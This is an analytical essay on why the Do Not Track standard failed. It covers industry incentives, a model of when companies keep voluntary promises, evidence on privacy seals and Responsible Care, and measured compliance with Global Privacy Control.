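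Users could not settle what Do Not Track meant because few of them had thought about it. *The Real Risks of Derailing Do Not Track* cites a survey from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that nearly 90% of people had never heard of it. In an exchange published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2011), one side warned that people would overestimate what the option did, and that calling it "do not track" could arguably be deceptive. The other replied that Do Not Call was immensely popular despite its exceptions for political and nonprofit callers. That is a reasonable defense of having some exceptions, but Do Not Call does stop most sales calls, and a Do Not Track setting that left all the collection in place would have been much further from its name.

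### The exceptions

Hardly anyone in the working group wanted to ban all data collection. A server needs a browser's network address to deliver a page, for example. Lee Tien of the EFF and Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped write the original DNT proposal, suggested letting third parties keep such routine data for two weeks and use it for any purpose. The harder question was what companies could keep for longer.

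According to W3C records, some members wanted to keep detailed browsing records for years to detect fraud and security threats. Advertisers wanted proof that their advertisements had run. An industry measurement body typically expected companies to keep that data for a year, though its president told the group that it had waived this when companies asked it to for privacy reasons. A representative of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), one of the DAA's member associations, said that US financial reporting law required companies to keep some records for up to seven years.

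Each request had a plausible justification, but together they would have let companies keep most of what they already had. Industry members also said they would store data for these purposes in the same physical database as marketing data, separated by access controls. Several consumer advocates concluded that they could not support this. On security, they preferred a "graduated response", in which a company collects more data only after it finds a problem.

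The most promising compromise came from the EFF, Mozilla and Stanford in June 2012. They proposed sorting users into groups of at least 1,024 people with similar interests. A cookie would tell the advertiser which group a user belonged to but would not contain enough information to identify her. Advertisers said they were open to targeting groups but insisted on keeping a unique identifier for each user to do the sorting. The advocates considered that identifier the main problem.

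The group also had to decide what a site could do with its own visitors' data. It agreed early that first parties would face looser rules, which made the definition of a first party very important. An early W3C draft listed rival definitions. Suppose a news page includes a social network's button. Under one definition, the social network would be a third party unless it could infer with high probability that the user had knowingly and intentionally communicated with it. Under another, it would become a first party as soon as the user interacted with the button.

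*Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) contains the final rules. A first party may collect and use its visitors' data, including to choose advertisements, but may not pass it to third parties that could not have collected it themselves. Some members had complained that this approach would favor large companies that people visit directly. Third parties get four exceptions: limiting how often someone sees the same advertisement, billing and auditing, security, and fixing bugs. They must publish how long they keep the data and may not use it for anything else. There is no separate exception for audience measurement or market research, although a company may count, for billing, the unique visitors who saw an advertisement.

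These rules are reasonably specific, and an auditor could have worked with them. But they did not reach the last stage before formal approval until April 2016, more than two years after the DAA left the working group.

### Microsoft turns the signal on

In late May 2012, three months after the White House event, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send "DNT: 1" by default. Lynch (2012), Microsoft's chief privacy officer, explained that the signal would be on in Windows 8's "Express Settings" and that customers could switch it off by choosing "Customize". The DAA objected on June 1, and later that month the working group reached a consensus that browsers should not send DNT by default.

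The argument for this rule was that companies would treat the signal as a person's wish only if they believed a person had chosen it. But it was hard to say what counted as choosing. Fielding and Singer let a browser ask users for their preference when they first opened it, or infer one if they chose a "high" privacy setting. They also accepted that using a browser called "UltraPrivacyFred" might imply a preference. A person who clicked "Express Settings" had made some kind of choice, but hardly a considered one about tracking.

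On October 1, 2012, the board of the Association of National Advertisers (2012) wrote to Microsoft's chief executive that turning on Do Not Track by default would make its members' advertising less effective. Eight days later, the DAA announced that it would not require members to honor a signal that a browser had set automatically. Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track* reported that the DAA's enforcement bodies would not penalize companies that ignored such a signal. The DAA called the signal "browser-manufacturer choice".

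DAA officials said their White House promise had applied only if DNT was not on by default, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*. The part of the February statement that W3C quotes contains no such condition, though its reference to consumers expressing their preferences arguably implies one. The DAA was right that a default signal is weak evidence of what a user wants, but so is the absence of a signal, which companies readily treated as permission to track.

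By July 2013, the default had clearly affected the industry's position. Mike Zaneis, the IAB's general counsel, told the working group that his members were receiving DNT from 20–25% of users and expected the figure to approach 50% soon. He said they would have treated the signal as an industry opt-out early on, but that this was "no longer tenable". Shane Wiley of Yahoo said that many experts predicted rates above 50%, possibly even 80%, partly because antivirus programs and Wi-Fi routers could add the signal without asking anyone. Mozilla's representative asked for a published study supporting these forecasts, and the chairs concluded that the extent of the problem was unclear. For comparison, fewer than 2 million Americans, or less than 1%, had adopted the DAA's own opt-out by April 2013.

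The DAA's proposal for the compliance document, submitted that June, was correspondingly weak. It defined tracking as keeping or using a record that linked a person or device to the sites they had visited, so a company could delete the sites' addresses and keep what it had inferred from them. Wiley gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234, with a score of 4 for interest in off-road vehicles and 14 for intending to buy flowers. The company could keep updating these scores and using them to choose advertisements for someone who had turned DNT on.

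So the industry's version of DNT no longer included even "do not target". Aleecia McDonald, a former co-chair of the working group, pointed out that it restricted companies less than the DAA's existing opt-out did. Zaneis described it as "more of a data hygiene practice". The Online Publishers Association, whose members also made money from advertising, objected that it would not meet consumers' expectations. The group had needed two conference calls and many rounds of email to understand what the definition meant.

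### The advertisers leave

On July 15, 2013, the chairs rejected the DAA's text as the basis for further work and chose a stricter draft, which Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla supported. Mayer quit that month because he saw no viable path to consensus. Peter Swire, the co-chair responsible for the compliance document, resigned soon afterward to take a government appointment. The DAA then withdrew.

AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group* reproduces the DAA's letter. The DAA complained that after two years the group had not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent, and had not settled the limits on unique identifiers or the effect of a user's choice. It also accused Swire of discarding W3C's procedures, and argued that W3C knew how to build consensus on technology but not on public policy. The DAA said it would start its own process to evaluate how browser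 signals could be useful. About a year and a half earlier, it had promised to have such signals working within nine months.

The complaint about definitions was accurate, though the DAA's members were among those who had failed to agree on them. Several of those members, including the IAB, stayed in the group.

W3C then asked the remaining participants what to do. Twenty supported disbanding and 22 opposed it, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates, Online Advertisers Want Online Tracking Talks To End*. The supporters included both advocates and advertisers, who had agreed on very little for two years. The leaders preferred to publish a basic version quickly and improve it later, but only 18 participants supported that plan and 24 opposed it.

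The group continued anyway. On April 3, 2015, Microsoft (2015) announced that future versions of its browsers would not turn DNT on by default. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims disabling Do Not Track will protect your browsing privacy* reported the company's reason, which was that websites could otherwise argue that the signal did not reflect the user's preference. Some sites had already decided to ignore DNT, and a reader's post in Slashdot's *Microsoft To Stop Enabling 'Do Not Track' By Default* named Yahoo as one of them. Removing the default did not lead to widespread compliance. W3C tried to adapt the signal to European consent rules in 2017, but closed the working group on January 17, 2019, because "adoption has not proceeded", according to the notice from Jia (2019).

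Users and browser makers adopted DNT much more readily than the companies receiving it did. In 2011 Mozilla reported that 17% of Firefox users in the United States and 11% elsewhere had turned it on. Firefox users probably cared more about privacy than most people, so these figures overstate its general popularity. Hils and colleagues count nine companies that ever publicly said they supported honoring it. Honoring the setting could cost a company a good deal of money, though users could turn it on for free. In August 2024, more than five years after W3C closed the project, Gahnberg found that most of the larger browsers still offered the setting but few websites honored it.

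### California's disclosure rule and a judgment in Berlin

In 2013, California passed a law that required sites to disclose how they responded to the DNT signal but did not require them to honor it. This filled a gap in deception law, because a company now had to state its practice and could face legal trouble if the statement was false.

But a company could comply with the disclosure rule by truthfully stating that it ignored DNT. This was also the safest answer, because a company that promised to honor a signal with no agreed meaning might later have to defend its interpretation in court. Disclosure rules can work if customers or regulators respond to what companies disclose, but few customers knew the signal existed, and regulators had no rule requiring companies to obey it.

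LinkedIn told its users that it did not respond to DNT because nobody had standardized it. The Federation of German Consumer Organizations sued, arguing that this misled people into thinking the signal had no legal relevance. The Berlin Regional Court agreed. Baycloud's *Do Not Track still matters, in Europe as well as the US* dates the judgment to August 24, 2023. Meyer (2023) explains in *The 'Do Not Track' saga is not over* that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people object to tracking by automated means, and that the court considered DNT a valid way to do so.

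The ruling gave DNT some legal effect, but less than the headlines suggested. The court found that LinkedIn had broken competition law by misleading consumers, but did not order the company to respect the signal. The judgment was not yet final when the consumer groups publicized it, and LinkedIn said it would appeal. Still, the court rejected the unfinished standard as an excuse for dismissing DNT. It relied on an existing right in European law instead of waiting for W3C to define one.

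### Why the talks failed

Mayer blamed the advertising industry. In AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With Do Not Track*, he described its stance as a refusal to negotiate. The missed nine-month deadline and the 2013 proposal both support him. But in late April 2013 the DAA's general counsel had presented a draft framework under which third parties would not collect "tracking data" and a company that ignored DNT would violate the DAA's code. Nobody had formally agreed to the draft, but it suggests the industry was willing to concede something. Some advocates had fixed positions too, and said they would reject any standard that did not address unique identifiers.

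The industry seems to have changed its mind because of the number of signals. The April framework included measures to keep DNT off by default and let only users switch it on. At a meeting in California in early May, many participants doubted that such measures could work. The DAA then stopped trying to limit the signals and wrote a proposal that would require little of its members, however many signals they received.

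Microsoft's decision to turn the setting on by default probably sped up the collapse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the FTC and the industry already disagreed about collection before Microsoft announced it. In the United States, 17% of Firefox users had also turned the setting on themselves. Companies could cheaply honor an opt-out that fewer than 1% of people used, but a popular one would have been expensive however it became popular. Microsoft's reversal in 2015 is some evidence that the default was not the only obstacle, but it is weak evidence because the DAA had already left.

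The consensus process was partly to blame for the delay. The working group had 110 members, and W3C was asking companies to agree to rules that would hurt their business. The DAA and Mayer both complained that the procedures were unclear. But the group finished the signal document under the same procedures, and eventually produced a compliance document too. Companies did not adopt that either. A better-run process might have produced the rules in 2013, but it would not have given an advertising network a reason to follow them.

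The best explanation is that companies faced no penalty for deadlock. They could keep tracking whether the talks continued or failed. Mike O'Neill, an invited expert in the group, recalled in W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* that President Obama had said legislation would follow if the industry did not come up with a mechanism. That legislation never came. Deception law was little help because very few companies had promised to honor DNT.

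Browser makers could also threaten to block third-party cookies without advertisers' agreement. In 2013, Mayer thought this had shifted the leverage to consumers, and W3C's chairs warned of an arms race between blocking and more sophisticated tracking. But Chrome never blocked these cookies by default, so advertisers could leave the talks without losing them in every browser.

By 2018, O'Neill thought the project was stuck in a loop. Websites ignored DNT because no regulator enforced it, and regulators would not enforce it because the standard was unfinished. W3C was reluctant to finish it because browsers had not properly built the feature that let users make exceptions for particular sites, and browser makers saw no point in building that feature while websites ignored DNT.

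This complicates the three-condition hypothesis, because DNT's lack of regulatory backing and its lack of an agreed meaning caused each other. Gahnberg attributes the lack of enforcement in the United States to the lack of an agreed meaning, but advertisers also had little reason to agree on one without the prospect of enforcement. We cannot tell from DNT alone which mattered more. Global Privacy Control offers a better test, because its designers took its meaning from an existing law.

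## When does a company gain by keeping a voluntary promise?

The Do Not Track talks were hard partly because the participants had two problems to solve, which Gahnberg calls coordination and collaboration. In a coordination problem, such as agreeing on the signal's format, everyone gains by following the same rule and has little reason to break it. In a collaboration problem, such as getting companies to honor the signal, the parties need to work together to get a good result, but at least one of them gains by breaking the rule.

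Standards differ in whether anyone has to check compliance. Nobody polices the Internet Protocol, because a computer that gets it wrong can't connect. An advertising network that ignored the Do Not Track signal, "DNT: 1", kept its data and lost nothing unless somebody noticed and cared. Markets can sometimes reward compliance. Gahnberg's example is the Fairtrade label, which lets sellers charge more for goods that meet a standard. But someone has to monitor the sellers, or those who don't meet the standard could use the label too.

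The technical work on P3P and DNT went fairly well, but the standards failed when companies had to tell the truth about their data or give some of it up. They looked like coordination problems because a technical standards body ran them, but the harder problem was incentives. The two problems also interact, because an ambiguous signal gives an excuse to a company that wants to ignore it.

Evidence from Hils and colleagues suggests that advertising companies coordinate quite easily when they want to, although the paper describes the adoption of privacy signals as an unsolved coordination problem. In 2010 only 11 of 75 sampled advertising companies had a P3P policy, and almost none ever adopted DNT. In 2018 a European advertising trade body launched its own signal, the Transparency and Consent Framework, which records what a user has consented to. By February 2021, 684 companies had registered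 to receive it, each paying a yearly fee. DNT could only signal a user's refusal, but the framework's records of consent helped companies justify their data processing under European law.

### The compliance condition

A company that cares only about money will keep a voluntary promise if

C < pF + R + V

- C is the cost of keeping the promise, including lost revenue.
- p is the probability that breaking it leads to a penalty, and F is the size of the penalty, so pF is the expected penalty.
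- R is the extra profit from customers who prefer a company that keeps the promise.
- V is the value of averting a stricter law. It equals the reduction in the law's probability that results from this company's compliance, multiplied by what the law would cost the company.

R and V include only what the company would lose by breaking its promise. If customers reward the company equally whether it keeps the promise or breaks it, R is zero. P3P had this problem because Internet Explorer accepted false policies as readily as true ones.

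Suppose a website earns $1 million a year from advertising, spread evenly over its visits. If 10% of visits carry an opt-out signal and honoring it halves the revenue from those visits, keeping the promise costs $50,000 a year. If customers don't care and no law is expected, a $1.2 million fine (roughly what the retailer Sephora paid California in 2022) will deter the site from breaking its promise only if the chance of being fined in a given year exceeds 50,000 ÷ 1,200,000, or about 4.2%. A regulator would have to fine more than one offender in 24 each year.

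Whether a site gains by keeping its promise depends heavily on its size and on how long it could break the promise before regulators act. If breaking the promise saves a site $50,000 a year and regulators take three years to act, the site saves $150,000. A $1.2 million fine would then deter it only if the probability of being fined over those three years exceeded 12.5%. A site 100 times larger would save $5 million a year, so even a certain fine of $1.2 million would not deter it.

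The condition leaves out that some founders and employees will keep an expensive promise because they believe in it. It is also easy to explain any behavior afterward by supposing that the company valued its reputation, so testing the condition properly means estimating its terms before seeing what the company does. The condition would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if companies regularly kept costly promises when pF, R and V were all close to zero.

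### What is tracking worth?

The least certain number in the example is the 50% loss of revenue. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) studied advertising sales at a large US media company and found that having a visitor's cookie raised revenue by only about 4%. Google's *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (2019) reported an experiment on 500 large publishers in which turning off the cookies for some visitors cut revenue from those visitors by 52% on average. Google makes its money from advertising and had an interest in a high figure, but Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) also found 52% when they compared people who had used the industry's AdChoices opt-out with people who had not.

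The estimates differ by a factor of 13, and so does the cost of honoring the signal. The table uses the same $1 million site and $1.2 million fine. It shows the yearly cost of compliance, and then how likely a fine must be to outweigh that cost.

| Share of visits with the signal | If honoring it loses 4% of revenue | If honoring it loses 52% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400 (0.03%) | $5,200 (0.4%) |
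| 10% | $4,000 (0.3%) | $52,000 (4.3%) |
| 50% | $20,000 (1.7%) | $260,000 (21.7%) |

The first row roughly matches the use of the advertising industry's own opt-out, and the last row roughly matches the use of DNT that the industry came to expect. On either estimate, honoring DNT would have cost about 50 times as much as honoring the opt-out, which fits the industry's change of mind in 2013 fairly well.

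None of these estimates shows what would happen if every site stopped tracking at once. In Google's experiment, advertisers could move their spending to visitors who still had cookies. If no visitors had cookies, advertisers would probably spend some of that money on visitors without them. A site that is alone in honoring the signal may therefore lose much more than it would if its competitors honored it too, which makes this a collaboration problem.

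### Promises made to avoid a law

Economists have mostly studied V, the value of averting a law, in environmental policy, where polluters often promise to clean up before a legislature makes them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) assumes that consumers who want a law must pay to organize for it, so companies can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble. The paper uses membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and finds that companies reduced their toxic releases more when the threat increased. This supports the theory, although places with many conservationists may also have more customers and neighbors who dislike pollution and would put pressure on companies even without the threat of a law.

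Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, asks whether a polluter will keep a promise that nobody can enforce in court. In his model a regulator and a polluter agree on a cut in pollution, B. If the polluter doesn't deliver, the regulator asks Congress for a law requiring a cut of L. The polluter can weaken that law with campaign contributions, x, but they cost money too. It keeps its promise only if

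C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)]

Here C is the cost of a given cut in pollution, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the polluter gives to future costs. This compliance condition assumes there are no fines and no customers who reward the cut, so the polluter's only reason to comply is the threatened law.

Suppose the cost of cutting pollution rises with the square of the cut, and Congress gives equal weight to public welfare and campaign contributions. The law would then require 50% of the socially best cut, and the polluter would spend as much on lobbying as on compliance. To avoid both expenses, a polluter that weighed future costs as heavily as present ones would keep a promise to make 71% of that cut, more than the law would require. If it gave future costs half as much weight, it would keep a promise of 50%, and at a quarter of the weight, only 35%. Without the threat of a law, it would cut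 nothing.

An impatient polluter may also sign an agreement it intends to break, because signing delays legislation. Critics of P3P accused the industry of something similar.

Glachant assumes that the regulator is benevolent, notices a broken promise and always responds by seeking a law. These assumptions are generous for US privacy policy, where the FTC asked Congress for a law in 2000 and didn't get one. His conclusions about when promises work better than laws are also somewhat fragile. In the 2004 version, promises do better when Congress resists lobbying and the polluter is patient, or when neither is true. According to the abstract of the published version, Glachant (2007), *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, they instead do better when lobbying is very effective and both sides are patient. The more basic prediction, that promises weaken as the threat of a law recedes, doesn't depend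 on whether promises or laws work better. It would be doubtful if promises usually survived the loss of the threat, or if companies facing a serious threat kept their word no better than others.

Membership in the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) gives a rough test of the theory. Advertising companies founded this self-regulatory group after the FTC reported to Congress on web privacy in 1998, and its members offered opt-out cookies. According to Hils and colleagues, the NAI started with 12 members and had four left in 2004, when the pressure for a privacy law had faded. By 2010, after the FTC had taken up behavioral advertising again, it had 75. The theory predicts this pattern, but online advertising also slumped and recovered in those years, and membership does not show that a company kept the NAI's rules.

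Glachant also treats the polluters as a single company, or as an industry that has already agreed to act together. This leaves out a serious difficulty that Lenox (2004) emphasizes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*: when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often bears the cost. Suppose 100 websites face a law that would cost each of them $500,000, and the law would become 20 percentage points less likely if they all honored an opt-out signal. Each site would then gain $100,000 and lose $50,000 in advertising. But if every site contributes equally, one site's compliance lowers the probability by only 0.2 points, which is worth $1,000 to it, so each site does better by leaving compliance to the others. With five companies instead of 100, each one's compliance would be worth $20,000 to it, which is much closer to the $50,000 it would lose but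 still too little.

### When customers can't tell who keeps the promise

R depends on customers being able to tell honest companies from the rest. Privacy seals were supposed to help them do so. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether they did, using about half a million popular websites. He measured trustworthiness with data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs that sites offered to check them for spyware.

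A seal helps customers judge a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. Edelman found the reverse for TRUSTe, the best-known certifier. In January 2006, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites in the sample (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. A well-informed customer should therefore have trusted a site less for having the seal. The result held when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

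TRUSTe's privacy seal was prone to adverse selection, in which the people most eager for a deal are the ones the other side should least want. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site may gain a lot. A dubious site needed little more than the fee of up to $7,999 a year to get the seal, because TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. TRUSTe also earned money by certifying a site but nothing by refusing, and it had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years.

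Seals like TRUSTe's should become worthless once customers realize they are unreliable. Edelman suggests that they survive because some customers learn slowly and keep trusting a reputation that earlier, better members earned. If so, member quality should decline over time. By his measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 members were untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. However, he had no historical data on the sites' behavior, so he assumed that any site that was untrustworthy in 2006 had always been untrustworthy.

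TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. That shows TRUSTe did some checking, but not that its members were better than other sites. A stronger objection is that Edelman measured spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not promise to prevent, so an "untrustworthy" site could have been following all of TRUSTe's rules. But customers probably understood the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

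His explanation would be wrong if seals that required little checking usually went to better sites, or if stricter checking made no difference. On the second point, he compared TRUSTe with BBBOnLine, which examined applicants more closely. Only three of BBBOnLine's 287 certified sites were untrustworthy. That is a smaller share than among uncertified sites, but the difference rests on just three sites and was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow, and it later closed its privacy program to new applicants.

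### The chemical industry's experiment

Responsible Care, a program of the US chemical industry's main trade association, tested whether companies would keep a promise without any formal penalty. The association launched it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so each company's reputation depended partly on its competitors. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no pollution limits, members graded themselves, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

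*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, tests two conflicting predictions about companies that join a self-regulation program. Members might improve faster than other companies because of peer pressure, new norms and shared advice, or more slowly because membership protects them from criticism whether or not they improve. King and Lenox could test this because US law required factories to report their toxic emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

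Larger companies, better-known companies, and companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the period, so an industry report could have shown impressive progress by leaving out the comparison with non-members.

The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The codes also covered more than emissions, so the program might have helped in other ways, such as by reducing accidents. King and Lenox's explanation would be wrong if companies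 in programs without penalties usually improved faster after joining than similar companies that stayed out.

Responsible Care differed from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that one detailed study credits with making US nuclear plants much safer. The institute had fewer members, who competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. It twice disclosed its findings about a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programs discipline members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and that more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

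### A model of AI companies that can opt out

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the choice for AI developers as a race between two companies for a large prize. In each round, a company can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning the most.

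Suppose skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above about 78%, companies choose safety without outside pressure. Below about 33%, they skip the precautions and are better off as a group for doing so. Between these levels, they face a collaboration problem. They would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to race because a reckless company that avoids disaster beats a careful one and takes the whole prize.

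Han and colleagues then let the companies in their model promise each other to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If a company breaks it, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A company that makes no promise can't be punished, but it gives up the chance to race against a slower competitor, because a careful company drops its own precautions when its rival won't commit.

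At intermediate levels of risk, companies behaved safely more often with these promises than with punishment alone. At low risk, they could decline to promise and innovate freely, whereas punishing all risk-taking slowed them down unnecessarily. These results depended on sanctions that hurt the offender. When punishment was inefficient, some companies promised to be safe and then cheated. So "voluntary" in the paper's title refers only to making the promise, which companies must then keep, much as they must under deception law.

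These results come from calculations and simulations that rest on strong assumptions. The model assumes that every breach is detected, that someone can slow the offender down, and that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. Any judgment that risk-taking is the better collective outcome therefore includes the companies' gains but leaves out harm to anyone else. If an AI disaster could also hurt the public, safety would be worth enforcing at much lower levels of risk, and a company's freedom to opt out would look considerably worse. The model's central claim would be in doubt if AI companies kept unenforced safety promises as reliably as enforceable ones, or if the prospect of real penalties led most of them to stop promising and take more risks.

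## What changed when the law backed almost the same signal?

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is the nearest thing to an experiment on Do Not Track (DNT). A coalition of privacy groups, browser makers, publishers and academics released the first draft in October 2020, less than two years after W3C closed the DNT working group. When a user turns GPC on, her browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests, just as DNT added "DNT: 1". Scripts on the page can also read the setting.

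The main difference is who decides what the signal means. W3C's members had tried to write their own rules on tracking. Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues explain in *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* (2023) that the GPC draft leaves the signal's legal meaning to lawmakers and regulators, so the meaning can differ from place to place. In California, the signal means the user is exercising a right she already has.

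### What California law requires

The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020. It lets residents tell a business to stop selling their personal information, and voters later extended this right to "sharing". Selling covers any transfer of data "for monetary or other valuable consideration". Sharing covers transfers for advertising based on a person's activity across different companies' sites, even if nobody pays. The law applies only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as collecting the data of at least 100,000 consumers.

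California became the first state to give opt-out signals legal force, through rules its attorney general made in August 2020, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Survey of Current Universal Opt-Out Mechanisms*. The attorney general confirmed in 2021 that GPC counted. The duty now appears in section 7025 of the state's privacy regulations, which the California Privacy Protection Agency, or CalPrivacy, is amending. In CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a business that sells or shares data must treat the signal as a valid request to stop. The request covers the browser or device, any profile the business has attached to it, and the person, if the business knows who she is. The business can't demand more information before complying. The signal overrides any earlier permission she gave that site to sell her data, though the business may tell her about the conflict.

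California also dealt with default settings, which had caused so much trouble for DNT. Its regulators accept that choosing a privacy-protecting browser is a choice about one's data. The browser Brave turns GPC on for all its users and doesn't let them turn it off.

The older argument over whether companies should stop collecting data or only stop using it to target people mostly went away because the law restricts transfers of data. A shop can still record everything a visitor does on its own site. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026), slides by Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues for a CalPrivacy session, lists three ways for a site to comply. It can stop using outside companies, contact them without giving them personal data, or give them the data on condition that they act only as its service providers. The third option lets a good deal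 of collection continue. GPC got a workable definition partly because it restricts less than many privacy advocates had wanted DNT to restrict.

### Passing the choice to advertisers

A news site that receives the signal has to tell its advertising partners about it. The IAB, the advertising trade association that took part in the DNT talks, designed a four-character code for this called the US Privacy String. When Zimmeck and colleagues visited *The Washington Post*'s site from a California address, the code was "1YNY". After they sent a GPC signal, it changed to "1YYY", with the Y in third place showing that the visitor had opted out. From an address outside California, the code was "1---", meaning the site didn't consider the California law applicable.

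In January 2024 the IAB replaced this code with a longer one, the Global Privacy Platform string, whose California section has 21 bits for opt-out preferences. Many sites also buy OneTrust's consent software, which records the signal in a cookie. A site can also post a small public file to declare that it honors GPC.

These codes are useful to researchers because anyone can read them from outside. But like P3P's tokens, they are only statements, and an advertising company that receives "1YYY" could ignore it.

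The order in which a web page loads can also cause problems. If an advertiser's code loads before the consent software, the advertiser may receive the visitor's data before the site has recorded her choice. The browser sends GPC with its first request, so a site that reads the signal directly can avoid this.

### How many sites comply?

Zimmeck and colleagues ran the first large test in August 2022. Their software analyzed 1,806 sites and found the US Privacy String on 464. Only 54 of the 464, or 12%, showed the visitor as opted out after receiving GPC, and 16 of those had already done so before the signal.

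A later study by Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, *Websites’ Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), checked 11,708 sites for all four indicators: both IAB codes, OneTrust's cookie and the public file. In each of three rounds, the software visited every site through a Los Angeles address, read the codes, sent a GPC signal, reloaded the page and read the codes again. A site passed only if every code it used recorded the opt-out.

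| | Dec. 2023 | Feb. 2024 | Apr. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with evidence of selling or sharing data | 9,578 | 9,689 | 9,760 |
| Of these, sites using at least one code | 3,226 | 3,402 | 3,566 |
| Sites where every code recorded the opt-out | 1,411 | 1,473 | 1,620 |
| As a share of sites using a code | 44% | 43% | 45% |
| As a share of all sites selling or sharing | 15% | 15% | 17% |

People usually quote the percentages in the fourth row, but these leave out the sites that used none of the codes, which were roughly two-thirds of those that sold or shared data. The study could show compliance at only about 15% of all the sites that sold or shared data.

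The true rate is probably higher. Some sites without a code may honor GPC in a way outsiders can't see, and others are too small for the law to cover. Hausladen and colleagues estimated that between 4,465 and 5,929 of the December 2023 sites had enough Californian visitors for the law to cover them. If all 1,411 passing sites were among them, 24–32% of the covered sites demonstrably complied.

Compliance probably rose by a fairly large amount, but the 12% and 45% figures are not directly comparable. The 12% is for one code, the US Privacy String, on sites that the researchers picked because they seemed to use it, while the 45% is for up to four codes in a differently chosen sample. It is fairer to compare the 12% with later results for the US Privacy String alone, which recorded the opt-out on 39% of the sites using it in December 2023 and 44% in April 2024. The sites were still different,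 but the code and several of the researchers were the same.

Many of the failures look like accidents, and as with P3P's faulty policies, a single company's decision could affect many sites. After a GPC signal, about two-thirds of the OneTrust cookies recorded an opt-out, but in April 2024 only 15% of the newer IAB strings with a relevant section recorded an opt-out from sales. This was partly because of a bug at Raptive, which handles advertising for 192 of the sites. Its code checked for GPC too late on a new visitor's first page. Raptive fixed the bug when the researchers reported it, and the fix would have raised the 15% to 36%. Forty-one sites belonging to the newspaper publisher Lee Enterprises failed in December, passed in February and failed again in April.

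Zimmeck and colleagues had also checked 64 sites by hand and found that 52 didn't comply. In April 2022 they emailed the operators of the 47 sites they could find addresses for, offering help and warning that they would report their findings to the attorney general. One operator accused them of a "poorly veiled attempt at blackmail". By August, 14 of the 47 sites had started honoring GPC, and the operator of another had explained that it didn't sell data. There was no proper control group, but the result suggests that a fair number of companies either hadn't known about the duty or hadn't expected anyone to check.

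Most of these researchers worked at Wesleyan University, a founding organization of GPC. Consumer Reports disclosed Wesleyan's role when the two organizations published a joint study of 40 online retailers, many of which appeared to ignore opt-out signals. It is hard to say which way this interest would bias the compliance figures, since low compliance makes GPC look ineffective but strengthens the case for enforcement.

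### What happens to the cookies

Another way to test the signal is to count advertising cookies in the browser, without relying on a site's codes. In *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025) studied tracking cookies that a user accepts on one site and her browser then sends to the same tracker from other sites, before she has answered their cookie banners. Turning GPC on reduced these cookies by 30% on average. The researchers ran the test in August 2024 from a server in the European Union, so it doesn't measure compliance with California law. They also visited each site only once with GPC on, about a month after the visits they compared it with, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation.

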